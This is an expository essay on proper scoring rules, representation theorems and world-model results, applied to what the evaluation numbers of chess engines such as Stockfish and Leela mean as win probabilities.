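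Mark Schervish proved the general result in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). He extended work that *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces back to Shuford and colleagues in 1966. Any non-negative weighting of the cut-offs produces a proper scoring rule, and apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule can be produced this way. If almost every cut-off has positive weight, the rule is strictly proper, meaning that only an honest report gets the best expected score. In *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein (2017) interprets the weight on a cut-off as the chance of facing a decision with that cut-off multiplied by what is at stake in it. In his example, Alice takes an umbrella if her probability of rain is above 2/5. If this is the only decision she will ever base on that probability, 0.41 serves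 her as well as 0.99.

Leonard Savage had described the same family of rules geometrically in 1971. Draw a curve φ that never bends downwards, and draw its tangent at the forecast x. The penalty is the height of the curve above that tangent at the actual outcome y:

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

With φ(t) = t², this equals (y − x)², the Brier score again. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that the curvature φ″(θ) is the weight on cut-off θ. Where φ is straight, no decisions have cut-offs, and all forecasts in that range share one tangent and get the same score.

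| Scoring rule | Weight on cut-off θ | Decisions that count most |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | constant | all equally |
| Logarithmic | 1 / (θ(1 − θ)) | those with cut-offs near 0 or 1 |
| Spherical | highest at θ = 0.5 | those near even odds |
| Share of wrong yes-or-no guesses | all at θ = 0.5 | only those at even odds |

The weights can change which forecaster comes out ahead. Dimitriadis and colleagues examined solar flare forecasts in which the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But the Korean forecasts had an infinite logarithmic score, because at least once they gave zero probability to what then happened. Levinstein doubts that any standard scoring rule fits real decisions exactly. Someone deciding whether to insure a house cares a lot whether the chance of a fire is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, but hardly at all whether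 it is 1 in a million or 1 in ten million.

Anyone who trains a system on varied bets chooses these weights, even if unintentionally. If the trainer spreads the cut-offs evenly but keeps the original points of 1 and −k, the weight becomes proportional to 1/(1 − θ). The penalty for a forecast of x is then 1 − x if the answer is right and −ln(1 − x) − x if it is wrong. Only an honest forecast minimizes the expected penalty, as before, but the penalty for overconfidence has no upper limit, while the penalty for underconfidence never exceeds 1. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) sets the weights deliberately, so that AI agents receive a larger penalty for forecasting success and then failing.

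### When the forecaster also picks the action

The derivation assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event, but an agent that picks moves affects the events it forecasts. This creates a conflict, which Oesterheld and Conitzer analyse in *Decision Scoring Rules* using the example of a firm and an expert. The expert recommends an action and predicts its outcome. The firm follows the recommendation and pays the expert based on the prediction and the outcome.

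Rewarding an expert only for accurate predictions can give it a reason to recommend a worse action. Suppose the best action leads to any of four outcomes with equal chance, while a bad action leads to one poor outcome for certain. Under a version of the Brier rule that gives better predictions higher scores, an honest expert expects a score of 1/4 for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a scheme never gives the expert an incentive to recommend a worse action, it can strictly reward honesty about only one feature of the recommended action's outcome, its expected utility. It cannot strictly reward honesty about the variance or the probability of a particular outcome.

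Giving the expert a fixed share in the firm's profits is enough to obtain the best recommendation, but it doesn't reveal the expected utility. To obtain both, the firm can offer shares at a continuous range of prices. The expert buys until the price reaches what they expect a share to be worth, so the price at which they stop reveals their estimate. The fixed share resembles choice-only training, and the range of prices plays the same role as the many values of k.

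### Ramsey and Savage

Reading beliefs from any of these bets assumes that an extra point is always worth the same to the agent. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* objects that people often avoid risk, and that reporting a probability for money is itself a risky choice. A cautious person might stay silent at k = 9 because they dislike large losses, not because they doubt the answer.

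The philosopher Frank Ramsey showed in 1926 how to measure beliefs and values together. He gave the first representation theorem, a proof that any agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility, with some probability for each event and some utility for each outcome. The measurement has three steps.

1. Find an event E that the agent doesn't care about in itself, such as the fall of a coin. If the agent prefers outcome A to outcome B but is indifferent between "A if E, otherwise B" and "B if E, otherwise A", then E has probability 1/2.
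2. Use E to compare differences in value. If the agent is indifferent between "A if E, otherwise D" and "B if E, otherwise C", then A exceeds B by as much as C exceeds D. Enough comparisons like this put all outcomes on an interval scale.
3. Measure any other event, such as rain, by finding an outcome M that the agent values exactly as much as "A if it rains, otherwise B". The probability of rain is then (M − B)/(A − B). If A is worth 10, B is worth 0 and M is worth 7, the probability is 0.7.

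The method assumes that an event like E exists, that all such events give the same answers, that preferences are transitive, that no outcome is infinitely better than another, and that there are enough outcomes to find a match whenever one is needed. The third step also assumes that A is worth as much inside a gamble as on its own. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* separates measuring degrees of belief from justifying claims about how rational beliefs must behave, and criticizes decision theorists for often conflating the two. Only the measurement problem matters for reading a value estimate as a belief.

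Savage's 1954 theorem starts from acts, which assign a consequence to every possible state of the world. The table gives his seven postulates in plain terms, following the summary in Karni and Schmeidler's *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (1991).

| Postulate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| P1 | The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive |
| P2, the sure-thing principle | If two acts have the same result when it rains, that shared result does not affect the choice between them |
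| P3 | If one consequence is better than another, it is better in every state |
| P4 | Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize |
| P5 | The agent is not indifferent to everything |
| P6 | The agent can divide the states so finely that changing the result in any one piece never reverses a strict preference |
| P7 | A technical condition for acts with infinitely many consequences |

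P4 lets us define "more likely" through bets, and P6 lets us put a number on the probability. For example, if an agent would rather bet on rain than on drawing one of balls 1 to 69 from an urn of 100 numbered balls, but would rather bet on drawing one of balls 1 to 71 than on rain, its probability of rain is between 0.69 and 0.71. Finer divisions narrow this range to a single number.

The theorem requires preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states, including many that no agent will ever face. A chess engine, for example, chooses among legal moves, never between a prize if White wins and a prize if someone draws one of seventy balls.

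### Stakes that vary with the event

Suppose someone is indifferent between receiving a dollar if it rains and receiving a dollar if it stays dry. Savage's method gives rain a probability of one half. But perhaps money is worth twice as much to this person in the rain, when everyone wants a taxi. The same indifference then implies that the probability of rain is one third, because 1/3 × 2 equals 2/3 × 1.

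Karni and Schmeidler show how general the problem is. In an expected utility

Σᵢ pᵢ·uᵢ(aᵢ)

where aᵢ is what the act delivers in state i, one can multiply the utility in each state by any positive number, divide that state's probability by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to one. Every choice stays the same. Once utility may vary with the state, any set of positive probabilities fits the agent's choices.

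Choices can reveal some differences in utility between states. In an example from Karni and Schmeidler, a person's utility equals the amount of money in one group of states and its square root in another. Event F, in the first group, has probability 1/20, and event G, in the second, has probability 1/3. With a prize of $100, betting on F is worth 100/20, or 5, and betting on G is worth 10/3, so the person bets on F. With a prize of $25, the values are 1.25 and 1.67, so the person bets on G. The preferred bet depends on the prize, which violates P4. In the taxi example, however, rain doubles the utility of every prize, so the preferred bet never changes. All seven postulates can then hold, even though the theorem gives rain a probability of 50 percent for someone who believes it is one third.

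Watching this person learn would not settle the matter either. If a weather report is twice as likely before rain as before a dry day, seeing it raises the probability of rain from 1/2 to 2/3 in the first case and from 1/3 to 1/2 in the second. Because the second case also doubles the utility of money in the rain, a dollar in the rain is then worth twice a dollar on a dry day in both cases, so the person's choices would still be the same.

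The problem arises in the question-answering game too. Suppose that on medical questions, training gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. The cut-off is then 60 percent, so a system with a 65 percent chance of being right will answer. An observer who assumes a right answer earned only 1 point will wrongly conclude that the system's probability is above 75 percent. The system's trainers know the points, so they are better placed than someone watching strangers bet, provided the system's choices still reflect those points.

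Economists have repaired the theorem by adding evidence. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) also uses the preferences a person would have under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states. If the person would value a dollar in the rain twice as highly even when told that rain and dry weather were equally likely, the factor of two comes from utility and can be divided out. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) argues that this system does not guarantee a unique answer, because the hypothetical probabilities are chosen arbitrarily, but finds that a system by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises that second system by combining preferences over ordinary acts with preferences over lotteries that determine both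 the state and the prize.

Nobody can choose whether it rains, so with people this extra evidence has to come from hypothetical questions. The designer of an AI system can instead put it in a simulator, set the chance of each event and observe what the system chooses.

### Whether the fitted probability is a belief

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that even when preferences meet the theorems' conditions and yield a unique probability, they are also consistent with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless one simply assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. For example, an agent could have a degree of belief of 9p + 1 wherever the theorem assigns a probability p. If the probability of rain is 0.7, the agent's degree of belief is 7.3 for rain and 3.7 for no rain, which add up to 11. If its decision rule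 subtracts 1 and divides by 9 before averaging, it makes exactly the same choices as an agent that uses the probabilities themselves.

*Realism and representations in decision theory* discusses when two such descriptions are different psychologies and when they are one psychology in different notation. This example looks like a change of notation, like switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius. If a network stored 7.3 and converted it the same way in every decision, it would be reasonable to report a belief of 70 percent.

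A system with no such stored quantity is a harder case. A table that listed the right response to every question at every k would pass any test of preferences. In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg reject the idea that these theorems can define degrees of belief. Their caution seems right for trained networks. The theorems justify using the number 0.7 to predict the system's choices, but showing that the system itself uses such a number requires an intervention, like the one Kumaran and colleagues made on a language model's confidence.

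### Competence and world models

Savage's theorem also does not show whether the fitted beliefs are accurate. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note in *General agents contain world models* that one can assign a world model and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. They assume that the agent succeeds, rather than that it is rational, and ask what it must have learned.

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the current state, receives a goal, and picks actions without randomness. A simple goal might be to reach a certain state at the next step, or to reach it eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of up to n simple goals, or several such sequences joined by "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to either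 carry out a repair step by step or find an engineer.

The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of up to n parts, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that, for n above 1, its choices determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a transition that happens half the time, an optimal agent that can handle 51-part goals reveals the probability to within 0.1. With 5,001 parts, the error falls to 0.01. Even an agent that often fails reveals an accurate model if its goals are long enough. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. For a transition with probability 0.01 and goals with 51 parts, the error can be 0.02, twice the probability itself, so a competent agent need not have learned such transitions well.

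In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose pushing a stiff door opens it 70 percent of the time. The agent can aim for the door to open more than r times in 100 pushes, or at most r times, and its first action commits it to one goal. A perfect agent picks "more than r" up to r = 69 and "at most r" from r = 70 onwards. The point where it switches reveals the 70 percent, just as the move from answering to silence does in the question game.

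For agents that care only about the next step, however, Richens and colleagues prove that optimal choices put no useful bound on any transition probability. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

They also tried the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents did not meet the theorem's conditions, because each failed completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) has since extended the theorem to partially observed environments and to agents that act partly at random. The extended result also holds for less general agents, since goals that combine only two alternatives are enough.

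*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves an earlier theorem in which the environment varies instead of the goal. An agent that keeps performing well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it, and for an optimal agent the model is exact. Performing well under such changes requires more knowledge than pursuing many goals in one environment. If two variables always change together, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which causes which, until something changes one of them from outside.

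Both theorems recover the model from the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues say their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. In the door example, the agent's network might score the two goals 0.97 and 0.03, or 5 and 4, and the observer would recover the same 70 percent. The observer could then use the recovered model to calculate the chance of success from any state. A policy can therefore contain all the information needed for calibrated value estimates even if the values it computes are on some other scale.

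An agent might also have a good model but plan badly with it, and the method may then miss what the agent knows. Richens and colleagues offer a variant for an agent that is nearly optimal according to its own model. This variant returns that model, whether or not it is accurate, but has to assume that the agent has one.

### Fitness and truth in perception

Biologists and psychologists have had a similar dispute about evolution, which rewards organisms for what they do without directly checking their perceptions. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues compare two strategies. The "truth" strategy works out which state of the world is most probable and acts on the payoff of that state. The "fitness" strategy takes whichever option has the highest expected payoff, without estimating the state. They prove that the fitness strategy does consistently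 better, and take this to support the interface theory of perception, on which our perceptions are like icons on a computer screen, useful for acting but unlike what lies behind them.

A small example shows how the truth strategy loses. One patch of ground has a 60 percent chance of holding food worth 10 and otherwise holds nothing. Another has a 60 percent chance of holding food worth 7 and otherwise holds food worth 8. The truth strategy compares only the most likely values, 10 and 7, and picks the first patch, which averages 6. The fitness strategy picks the second, which averages 7.4. But an animal with accurate probabilities for all four possibilities would calculate the same averages and also pick the second. The theorem is therefore a good argument against acting on a single best guess, but a much weaker one against having accurate degrees of belief. It does show that an animal with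 one fixed payoff function can choose well using only expected payoffs, without accurate degrees of belief.

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, question the assumption of a single payoff. Their example is a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If laying eggs were all that mattered, the frog could see very salty and nearly fresh pools as the same colour, because they are equally bad. But if the best food lives in fresh water, a hungry frog that sees the pools this way can't find it.

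They tested the idea by simulating evolution. Each animal saw eleven quantities of a resource in two colours, red and green. Its perception counted as veridical, or true to the world, if every quantity of one colour was smaller than every quantity of the other. In each round the animals knew the current payoff function and picked the colour with the better average payoff, but they could not change which quantities looked red. Those that collected more left more offspring. After 1,500 generations, veridical perception was the most common kind in 8 percent of simulations with one payoff function, 12 percent with five, most of those with 200, and 97 percent with 2,000.

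Variety of goals therefore favoured accuracy, but only when there was a lot of it. In these simulations, "veridical" means only that two colours respect the order of eleven quantities. The simulations don't test whether a percept has the right absolute value. The result also depends on perception staying fixed while goals change, an assumption that Berke and colleagues defend for human vision but acknowledge is controversial. An animal that could change its colour scheme for each new goal would not need a single accurate one. A neural network that receives its goal as an input may be able to do this by computing a different set of scores for each goal.

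## The evaluation numbers of game engines

A chess engine has a single goal and never has to bet on the result, so its moves alone would only loosely determine its evaluation numbers. But most developers train on more than moves. Stockfish is open source, and its programmers describe every change in a short commit note, so readers can trace how search scores, game results and playing strength each shaped its evaluation numbers.

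### From a position to a move

Stockfish uses a small neural network called NNUE to give a position an internal value. It searches through the legal moves, the replies to them and so on, and scores the positions where it stops. It then works back from these scores by minimax to choose a move. It does this first at a depth of one half-move, then two, then three.

A complete search soon becomes impossible, because White has 20 possible moves at the start of the game alone. According to Stockfish's documentation, an engine that searched every move would get no deeper than about eight to ten, even if it scored millions of positions per second. Stockfish therefore skips moves that look poor, examines others less deeply, and follows important lines, such as checks, further. At high depths, Stockfish 15.1 considered only about 1.5 moves per half-move on average, so it sometimes misses a short checkmate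 that a complete search would find.

The score on the screen comes from this search. Usually it is the network's evaluation of the position at the end of the best line found, many moves ahead. But when the search reaches an ending listed as won in a tablebase, which is a complete solution for positions with few pieces, Stockfish reports a score near 200. A score of 199.50 means that Stockfish has found a forced way to reach such an ending in 50 half-moves. The same display therefore uses scores like +1.00 to indicate a chance of winning and scores like +199.50 to indicate a number of moves.

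### How Stockfish's network learns

Stockfish once scored positions only with a formula that experts wrote by hand and tuned with test games. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* announced a neural network for scoring positions in August 2020. Developers trained the network on millions of positions and their evaluations from moderate-depth searches, so that it could immediately estimate the score such a search would produce.

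The current training program also uses game results. It first converts an internal value v into an expected score, which is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw:

E(v) = ½·[1 + σ((v − m)/k) − σ((−v − m)/k)], with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The first σ term is the chance of winning and the second is the chance of losing, while m and k are constants. The target for each position mixes the search score with the result of the game, which is 1, ½ or 0:

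target = λ·E(search score) + (1 − λ)·result

Training then reduces the gap between this target and E(v) for the network's own value v, using something close to squared error.

*Dev Builds » 20240108-1734* (Xu, 2024) describes a training run in which λ, the weight on the search score, began at 1.0 and ended at 0.7. Suppose a group of similar positions has search scores equivalent to 0.80, but the average game result is only 0.70. Under squared error, the network does best by matching the average target, which at the end of training is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.70, or 0.77. Including the game results therefore removes only 30 percent of the error in the search scores.

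The search scores can also carry information about game results, depending on where they come from. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, the developers rescored all of the hundreds of billions of training positions with a network from Leela Chess Zero (Leela or Lc0), an engine whose networks learn from game results. Much of the information about results in Stockfish's network therefore comes indirectly, through Leela's scores.

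Xu's run also deliberately biased the network by raising the training loss by 10 percent wherever its prediction was above the target. Xu (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20240217-1611*, later raised this to 15 percent. Under squared error, with λ at 0.7, a position with a search score of 0.50 that leads equally often to a win and a loss would then get about 0.49. The error is tiny, but a proper scoring rule would not have introduced it. The developers kept the first biased network because it passed their match tests, winning 37,960 and losing 37,475 of 148,320 fast games. The run also used new data, so this result doesn't show how much the bias helped.

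### Weights tuned by winning games

Stockfish's developers have also used choice-only training on some of the network's weights. Their method, SPSA, nudges many weights at once in random directions, plays games between the nudged versions, and moves the weights towards the winner. This resembles the training of Pollack and Blair's backgammon program, except that Stockfish's weights start from a network that already predicts well.

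SFisGOD (2021) tuned the output layer, which computes the final number, over 800,000 very fast games (*Dev Builds » 20210628-1931*). Xu (2024) changed 229 weights one layer earlier (*Dev Builds » 20240709-1649*). Two weeks later, Xu (2024) changed 189 of the 256 output weights and all eight constants added to them (*Dev Builds » 20240723-1734*). Next Chess Move's *Update default main net to nn-1c0000000000.nnue* records another 489 changes.

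If SPSA doubled every weight and constant in the output layer, every score would double. This would not affect the choice of move in an ideal minimax search, but Stockfish skips lines whose scores fall short by fixed margins, so doubling the scores would change which lines it skips. Tuning on match results therefore favours whatever scale suits the margins, and that scale need not have any simple relation to the chance of winning. In the later of Xu's two runs, no output weight moved by more than 8 on a range from −127 to 127. Choice-only training has made small corrections to an evaluation already shaped by training on search scores and game results.

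The scale also affected a change unrelated to SPSA. In July 2022, the developers had to adjust a new network's scaling slightly before it passed their match test on standard chess, according to Next Chess Move's *Update default net to nn-3c0054ea9860.nnu*.

### What +1.00 has meant

Stockfish used to display its evaluation in pawns by dividing its internal value by 208, the value its old formula gave to a pawn in the endgame. The network's training did not require that unit to stay the same. VandeVondele (2022), in *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815*, calculated for each of four dates the internal value that corresponded to a 50 percent chance of winning. It was 237 in June 2020 and 348 in July 2022, so Stockfish displayed the same chance as +1.13 in 2020 and +1.67 in 2022. Someone comparing old and new analyses could have mistaken this change of scale for a change in the engine's evaluation of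 the position.

VandeVondele's solution, first released in version 15.1, was to divide by the value that currently corresponds to a 50 percent chance of winning, so that the display shows +1.00 at that point. The developers have to refit this constant from time to time. Nurnberg raised it from 372 to 377 (2025, *Dev Builds » 20250329-1054*) and later to 385 (2026, *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119*). On 1 September 2026, Nurnberg cut it to 304, using 109 million positions from about two million games (2026, *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504*).

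| Date | Internal value for a 50% chance of winning | Displayed score at that value |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 237 | +1.13 |
| June 2021 | 240 | +1.15 |
| April 2022 | 279 | +1.34 |
| July 2022 | 348 | +1.67 |
| March 2025 | 377 | +1.00 |
| January 2026 | 385 | +1.00 |
| September 2026 | 304 | +1.00 |

The engine displayed an internal value of 300 as +0.78 the day before the September change and as +0.99 the day after. The change affected only the displayed scores and percentages, so the engine's moves stayed the same. Nurnberg does not explain the large drop, but a new network is a plausible cause. *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (tony, 2026) introduced a network trained with a different optimizer, the procedure that adjusts weights during training, and the games for the refit began later that day. The new optimizer was meant mainly to make training cheaper. The network was slower and failed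 a test in fast games, but the developers accepted it because it won more very long games.

Nurnberg's fit also shows that the displayed score tracks winning chances unevenly. The table applies the fit to positions with 58 points of material on the board, counting a pawn as 1 and a queen as 9.

| Displayed score | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% | 0.50 |
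| +0.50 | 7.5% | 92.4% | 0.1% | 0.54 |
| +1.00 | 50% | 50% | under 0.1% | 0.75 |
| +1.50 | 92.5% | 7.5% | under 0.1% | 0.96 |
| +2.00 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 1.00 |

Raising the evaluation from 0 to +0.50 adds seven percentage points to the chance of winning, raising it from +0.50 to +1.00 adds 42, and raising it beyond +2.00 adds almost nothing. Readers who treat +0.50 as halfway to +1.00 will therefore badly misjudge the chance of winning, although they can use the table to convert evaluations into chances.

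The chance of winning at a given internal value also depends on how much material is left. In the same fit, a 50 percent chance corresponds to an internal value of 283 with all the pieces on the board and 344 with only 17 points of material left. A value of 304 therefore means a 50 percent chance of winning with 58 points on the board, but only about 35 percent with 17. The search compares internal values directly, so it treats these two positions as equally good. Buro's problem of comparing midgame and endgame scores persists in a mild form, even in a network that learned partly from results.

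### AlphaZero and Leela

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, has an output called the value head that predicts the result of the game. Training reduces the squared error (z − v)², where v is the prediction and z is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If a type of position leads to 40 percent wins, 30 percent draws and 30 percent losses, the best prediction is the average of z, which is 0.1, equivalent to an expected score of (1 + 0.1)/2, or 0.55. A second output suggests moves, and training pushes it towards the moves that the search explored most.

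AlphaZero's value is thus learned by prediction, and the search uses the sizes of the values as well as their order because it averages them over many continuations. But the value is the probability of a win only in games without draws. As Lc0's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* explains, both AlphaZero and early versions of Leela counted a draw as half a win. In one position that Leela analysed, the chances of a win, draw and loss were 39.5, 32.4 and 28.1 percent, so the expected score was 0.557. A position with an 11.4 percent chance of winning and no chance of losing has the same expected score. A player who needs a win to take the match should much prefer the first position, but an engine that stores only the expected score can't distinguish them.

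Since July 2019, Leela's networks have predicted the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. The Lc0 project illustrates the difference this makes with two drawn games from the final of the 17th season of TCEC, a championship for chess engines. In game 53, Stockfish displayed an evaluation of 0.0 from move 22 onwards, while Leela put the chance of a draw below 50 percent until move 50. In game 71, Leela put the chance of a draw very high from early on. These two results cannot show whether Leela's percentages were right, because checking them would take many games with similar forecasts.

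A forecast that gives separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss can guide different decisions. In an Armageddon game, a tie-break in which a draw counts as a win for Black, White can add the chance of a draw to the chance of losing. Leela has had a setting for this since 2020. According to the Lc0 project, it worked less well than the developers had hoped, partly because it had little effect on which openings Leela chose.

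### Whether a good evaluation has to predict results

Amir Ban, one of the programmers of the chess engine Junior, thought the field lacked an account of what an evaluation means and what could make it wrong. In *Automatic Learning of Evaluation, with Applications to Computer Chess* (2012), Ban proposes that an evaluation is right to the extent that it predicts results, and fits the evaluation to recorded games by a method close to Buro's logistic regression. Junior had used the method for ten years and won several world championships. He also tested the theory by showing that it could predict the known strength of chess programs.

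Fitting to results seems to have changed Junior's choice of moves as well as the size of its scores. In a passage quoted in the forum thread *Ban: Automatic Learning of Evaluation*, Ban reports that Junior began to play more daringly and give up material more readily. Other programmers in the thread had seen similar methods produce the same style. One of them suspected that the engine had learned to seek positions in which humans tend to go wrong, but the style remained when he retuned his program with fewer human games. These reports are informal, but they suggest that programmers setting weights by hand had missed information about which positions are better, and that game results contain it.

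The computer scientist Kenneth Regan, who uses engines to rate the quality of players' moves and to test for cheating, has the strongest evidence that scores follow a regular curve. Regan (2016), in *Magnus and the Turkey Grinder*, collected more than 100,000 positions from games between players rated close to 2000 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength. He sorted the positions by engine score and fitted the share of points that players went on to win with the curve

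f(x) = A + (1 − 2A) / (1 + e^(−Bx))

A is roughly the chance of throwing away a completely won game, about 1 in 40, and B determines how quickly an extra pawn raises the expected score. The fit was almost perfect. B was 0.8921 for Stockfish 7 and 0.9330 for Komodo 10, another leading engine. Players scored 70 percent on average when they were ahead by 1.01 pawns in Stockfish's evaluation or 0.96 in Komodo's, so multiplying Komodo's evaluations by 1.046 seemed to convert them to Stockfish's scale.

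But the conversion failed for other players. At a rating of 1750, Komodo's B was lower than Stockfish's, and across all ratings the ratio varied between 0.96 and 1.06. Regan estimates that a 5 percent uncertainty in the ratio shifts the measured strength of a 2000-rated player by 70 points. He suspects that the engines differ mainly in how they score the inferior moves that people play, which vary with rating. The engines also treat level positions differently. Komodo scored 48,693 positions at exactly 0.00 and Stockfish 43,176, while Stockfish gave more scores just above or below zero.

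Each engine's scores thus follow a smooth curve for each group of players, but there is no fixed conversion between the two engines' scores. A curve fitted to one group can be used to forecast results only for that group. The fit may also look better than it is, because Regan counted many positions from the same games, and all positions from one game share the same result.

A reader of Regan's article asked why an engine should need logistic scores to play well. The reader pointed out that programmers often tune their engines with logistic regression, so they may have built in the curve themselves. Regan replied that he had found the curve even in Rybka 3, from 2008, but he conceded that an engine can pass its scores through any increasing function before reporting them without changing the ranking of its moves. He had inferred that the engine Houdini did something like this, because its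 "calibrated" scores did not fit the curve. In notes for a seminar, University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Tuesday* (2025), he calls the possibility of such rescaling "the flaw in the arguments of Amir Ban".

Regan's objection shows that strong play doesn't prove an engine's scores are on a particular scale, and Stockfish's refit of September 2026 is a clear example. The objection doesn't refute Ban's practical claim. An engine that ranks positions well has learned much of what it takes to predict results, and fitting scores to results is a good way to learn it. Converting the scores to a different scale keeps that information, and anyone with enough games can recover the forecasts by fitting a new curve, though the engine's strength doesn't show which curve to use.

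### Tuning by order alone

Gomboc and colleagues tested how far an engine can get when its training uses nothing but order. They took 649,698 positions from *Chess Informant*, a series of books in which experts grade positions on the seven-step scale, and used samples of them to tune 11 weights of the engine Crafty so that its scores ranked positions as the experts did. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

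τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

If 80 of 100 pairs are in the same order and 20 are reversed, τ is 0.6. Applying any increasing function to Crafty's scores leaves τ unchanged, so τ doesn't measure how far apart the scores of two positions are. It does seem to track decision quality, because it rose from 0.21 to 0.64 when Crafty searched ten half-moves ahead instead of one.

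For the main experiment, they set all 11 weights to 50, which ruined the program's play. For instance, a bishop was now worth half a pawn instead of three pawns. They then raised τ step by step and played the result against the original Crafty, starting from two sets of opening positions.

| Tuning steps | Score in 60 games | Score in 400 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 12.5% | 6.9% |
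| 200 | 40.8% | 35.0% |
| 300 | 56.7% | 51.0% |
| 600 | 49.2% | 49.5% |

After 300 steps, the tuned program was as strong as one whose author had adjusted the weights by hand for years. The 56.7 percent score should not count as an improvement, because in a later match of 60 games between two programs with identical weights, one scored 53.3 percent. Still, the recovery from 2 to 51 percent is strong evidence that order is enough to tune these weights. Order did not set the unit of the finished scores, however. Gomboc and colleagues kept the value of a pawn at 100, and the other weights were tuned relative to it, with bishop and knight ending at about 285.

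Better agreement did not always mean better play. When Gomboc and colleagues started from Crafty's normal weights instead, the weight on king safety rose to almost four times its usual value, and after 125 steps the program scored only 34 percent. The cause was an uneven sample of 32,768 positions, drawn at random from a collection in which the experts considered 154,902 positions decisive for White but only 37,980 slightly better for Black. As a result, the tuning fit the common grades at the expense of the rare ones. With equal numbers of each grade, the program scored between 43 and 52 percent in most later matches. Training on order, like training on results, therefore requires representative examples.

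### Whose games the number describes

An evaluation can have an exact meaning and still describe games that nobody would play. Abramson and Korf, in *A Model of Two-Player Evaluation Functions*, complained in 1987 that textbooks defined evaluations as estimates of a position's "worth", "merit" or "promise". Defining the number as the result of perfect play would be precise, but in most positions nobody could calculate that result to check it. Judging an evaluation by how well a program plays with it confuses the evaluation with the search. They proposed the expected outcome, which is the average result if both sides play at random from that point:

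EO(G) = Σ P(leaf)·V(leaf)

The sum is over all the ways the game can end, where V is the result of each ending and P is the probability that random moves lead to it. Anyone can estimate this number by playing random games to the end, but it can be far from the result good players would reach. If Black has 20 replies, of which one wins at once and the other 19 lose at once, a competent Black player will win, yet under random play White has a 95 percent chance of winning.

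Even so, the number worked well for choosing moves. It led to about one-sixth as many errors as a standard evaluation in tic-tac-toe, and about one-third as many in a small version of Othello. In full-size Othello, with neither side looking ahead, a program that estimated the number from random games beat a standard evaluation by 48 games to 2, although it sometimes took an hour to choose a move. A forecast about random players can rank moves for serious play because positions that are easy to win with random moves are often good ones.

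Stockfish's and Leela's percentages are based on games between much better players, but still particular ones. Stockfish's come from its games against itself, and Leela's come from training games to which its developers added deliberate blunders for variety. A blunder can turn a won position into a lost game, so the developers now correct the training data for this effect. With strong recent networks, Leela gives a draw about a 58 percent chance from the starting position, which is a poor guide to a game between two club players.

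Regan's seminar notes state the problem as "whose win expectation will you use?" Since version 0.30, Leela has let users enter the players' ratings, and it adjusts the chances of a win, draw and loss to match. Users add 50 points to the ratings for each doubling of thinking time beyond fast games. Weaker players make more mistakes, so the program spreads the chances more widely for them, and a difference in rating shifts the chances towards the stronger player. The table shows both adjustments for a position worth +0.50, using the type of curve Stockfish uses. The spreads and the shift are invented for the example.

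| Players | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very accurate (spread 0.2) | 8% | 92% | under 1% |
| Less accurate (spread 0.5) | 27% | 68% | 5% |
| Less accurate, with White the stronger (score shifted to +0.80) | 40% | 57% | 3% |

Leela can also report a score on which +1.00 means a 50 percent chance of winning, as in Stockfish. The Lc0 project says this makes the two engines' scores directly comparable. Both engines now define +1.00 the same way, but the percentages still refer to different players unless the user's settings happen to match Stockfish's games against itself.

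The adjustment changes the forecast but does not weaken the search, a further limit that the Lc0 project acknowledges. Suppose White has a winning combination ten moves long that no club player would find. Leela finds it and reports a nearly certain win, even with both ratings set to 1500. The percentage then describes players who see as much as Leela but otherwise make mistakes like people rated 1500. Learning how often real players of that strength win from such positions would require comparing the forecasts with their games, as Regan did.

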